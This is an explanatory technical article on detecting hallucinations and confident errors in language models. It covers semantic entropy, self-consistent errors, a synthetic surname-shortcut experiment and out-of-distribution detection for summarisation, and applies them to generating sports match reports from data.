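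Another approach is to generate the text several times and see whether the versions agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a version of this that ignores differences in wording. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, treating two answers as equivalent if each followed from the other. They then calculated

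SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of meaning c and the sum runs over all the meanings found. If the model's word probabilities aren't available, P(c) can simply be the share of answers with that meaning.

Here is the result for ten reports on a game that the Herons won in overtime, using natural logarithms.

| What the ten reports claim | Semantic entropy | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|
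| Four "won in overtime", three "won in normal time", three "won in double overtime" | 1.09 | 4 |
| Ten "won in normal time" | 0 | 0 |
| Ten "won in overtime" | 0 | 10 |

The method correctly warns about the game on which the reports disagree. But ten identical mistakes get the same score as ten correct reports.

Farquhar and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy works using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that did not group answers by meaning.

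The method also works on longer texts. The team split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared several new answers to each question. A developer could do the same with a match report.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. They state that it "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", and they list errors learned from false training data and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation as separate problems. The overtime fault is a failure of generalisation, so the method is not designed to detect it.

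### Errors that are the same in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this limitation matters. They had models answer trivia and science questions, then sampled 15 more answers to every question a model got wrong. They classed an error as self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. The table shows the AUROC of several detection methods for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

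| Method | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same probe combined with one of a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's internal values to predict whether the network's answer is wrong. The researchers trained this one on the trivia questions and tested it on the science questions.

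Semantic entropy failed partly by definition, since the team selected errors on which every sample agreed. The decline of the other methods is more informative. The probe doesn't compare samples, yet self-consistent errors were also harder for it to distinguish from correct answers.

Larger Llama and Qwen models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors (the same mistake repeated across samples), or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. The models tested had 1 to 72 billion parameters and are several generations behind the current ones.

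Using a second model helped because different models often make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is encouraging for anyone who checks one company's model with another's, although the questions were about general knowledge, not match records.

Errors caused by false stored knowledge usually come with low uncertainty, according to *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025), which proposes its own uncertainty method. A model can also be highly certain of a wrong answer even though it can produce the right one, as in the cases *HACK* (2025) examines. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) re-evaluated 14 methods on two language models and found that the methods mostly measure expressed uncertainty.

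### The surname experiment

None of these results shows that a shortcut caused the confident errors. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this by creating a shortcut and controlling its strength. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date and city of birth, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. One of them, Gracie Tessa Howell, was born in Camden, New Jersey.

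The team linked each surname to particular values of these attributes. With probability ρ, a person got the value that belonged to their surname. Otherwise, the program chose one at random from all k possible values. The chance that someone's attribute matched their surname was therefore

ρ + (1 − ρ) / k

With 100 possible cities, about 90 per cent of the Howells would come from the same city if ρ = 0.9, but only 1 per cent would if ρ = 0.

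The researchers trained small language models on descriptions of 10,000 of these people and on questions and answers about 5,000 of them. For the detection test, they took 2,000 people from the training data, created strangers by changing their middle names, and asked the models where each person was born. A good detector would separate the answers about the original people from the answers about the strangers, which the models could only have guessed.

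Some detectors did this well when ρ was 0. As ρ rose, all types of detector got worse, including those based on word probabilities, attention and probes of the model's internal state. At ρ = 0.9, most no longer worked acceptably. The same happened when the team further trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, on the profiles.

If a surname reveals nothing about where someone comes from, a model that has no training data on "Gracie Nadia Howell" has to spread its probability over many cities, and a detector can pick up this uncertainty. But if nearly all Howells come from Camden, the model confidently answers "Camden" for her too, which leaves the detector little uncertainty to pick up.

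That confidence would even be justified for new people from the same source, since about nine in ten Howells would come from Camden, but it would be misplaced for the tenth or for a group of Howells from somewhere else. Confidence depends on how well the surname predicted the city in training, so users can't rely on it to detect when the surname predicts the wrong city.

Wang and colleagues also tried refusal training, in which the model learns from examples to answer "I don't know" about strangers. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about strangers and invented answers instead. They also correctly answered fewer questions about people they had learned about, and in a detailed breakdown, almost all of this lost accuracy came from unnecessary refusals. Increasing the model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

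A separate experiment linked the form of the question to the attribute it asked about. Error detection based on word probabilities was nearly perfect without this link, but its accuracy fell sharply as the link grew stronger.

### Why good generalisation can hide the problem

Wang and colleagues explain the result with a simplified mathematical model. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, and the size of the prediction, |f(x)|, serves as its confidence. In some regions a cue predicts the label 99 per cent of the time, while in the rest the labels are random. The best average prediction where the cue favours +1 is

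0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

and in the random region it is 0.

The team proved that certain methods that fit every training example and still generalise well will approach these values as the training set grows. Such a method gives unseen inputs in the cue's region a confidence close to 0.98, so no fixed threshold below 0.98 will flag them, including the one in 100 for which the cue is wrong.

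A method that only memorised its training examples would have no confidence about anything new, so unfamiliar inputs would be easy to detect, but it would be useless for writing about new games. The proof covers kernel regression, a class of methods that approximates very wide neural networks under certain conditions, so it makes the experimental results more plausible but doesn't prove that every language model behaves this way.

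### GPT-5 and other existing models

Nobody can set ρ in a model that already exists. For these models, Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia by comparing the articles that mention the subject of a question with those that mention the model's answer:

J = (articles mentioning both) / (articles mentioning either)

In one example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, a model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The association's overlap with "computer scientist" was about eight times as high as the academy's.

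For GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, both self-rated confidence and agreement over ten runs rose with J. The team could run the full set of detectors only on the two smaller models. On these, detection got worse as J rose, and most methods were barely better than guessing for the strongest associations.

This evidence is weaker than that from the surname experiment because the researchers did not control the associations. J can also be high because a subject is well documented, which would justify higher confidence. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the researchers tested only its confidence and consistency, not the other detectors.

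### What carries over when the data are at hand?

All these experiments tested recall, whereas a data-to-text system has the facts in its input, which makes a large difference. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages for their questions because recent models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. In the tests with counterfactual facts, models also usually followed their input.

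The surname result probably matters most for words that a model has to work out instead of copying. If the home team nearly always wins, a model could be as confident in "the hosts won" as in "Camden". This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues did not test writing from records.

Repeated sampling can still catch random slips, but agreement between samples should never exempt a report from comparison with its data.

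### Flagging unusual inputs before writing

A system could also refuse to write, or alert an editor, when a record looks unlike its training data. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested this on summarisation and translation. Their method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text inside the network. It calculates the average μ of the training embeddings and their spread Σ, and measures how far a new embedding z is from them:

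D(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The method then subtracts the same kind of distance to a broad collection of web text. A negative result means the input is closer to the training data than to general text, and a positive result means it is unusual.

The team trained PEGASUS on BBC articles and tested whether the method could distinguish them from other material. It compared the method with perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns its own output a lower probability. The scores are again AUROC, here measuring how well each method separates unusual inputs from ordinary ones.

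| Other material | Perplexity | Distance of the input | Distance of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Reddit stories | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chat conversations | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Perplexity was worse than guessing on the CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model assigned higher probability to its summaries of them than to its summaries of BBC articles. Some of these summaries were useless. For CNN articles, the model sometimes wrote only "All images are copyrighted".

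Ren and colleagues then used the distance to decide when to withhold a summary. Among BBC articles alone, the distance barely correlated with human ratings of quality (0.05), while perplexity correlated at 0.26. Across all the material, the distance correlated more strongly than perplexity (0.39 against 0.30), and a simple combination of the two reached 0.42. Withholding the summaries with the worst combined scores removed chats and Reddit stories first and raised the average quality of the rest.

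The method from Ren and colleagues needs access to the network's internal values and a sample of its training data. A developer who uses a commercial language model may have neither, but could apply the same idea to past match records with a separate embedding model. Ren and colleagues expected their method to work on models like GPT-3 but did not test it on them.

### Ordinary-looking inputs that break a shortcut

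Unusual inputs aren't always difficult. In the translation tests, none of the methods reliably recognised legal texts as different from the training data, probably because the texts shared so much vocabulary with it. The model translated them well anyway, so missing them did no harm.

Errors on familiar-looking inputs are more dangerous than errors on unfamiliar ones. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a classifier that learns to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them. It misclassifies a photograph of a landbird in front of a lake, although nothing in the photograph is unfamiliar. Similarly, a basketball report generator that has learned to name the home team as the winner will name the wrong team when the away team wins.

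| Record | Looks unusual | Breaks the home-team shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Home win, usual fields | No | No |
| Away win, usual fields | No | Yes |
| Home win, new attendance field | Yes | No |
| Away win, new attendance field | Yes | Yes |

A distance-based detector would probably flag the two records with the new field and pass the ordinary away win. Lowering its threshold would send more harmless records to editors and might still miss the away wins, because the two scores are only a small part of each record.

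Once grouping or a field-change test has identified the condition that causes the errors, the developer can write a rule for it. In the example of 1,000 reports, a rule that holds all 40 overtime reports for an editor would give the editor a chance to correct 24 of the 30 faulty reports. An editor who checked 40 reports at random would see about one of the 30.
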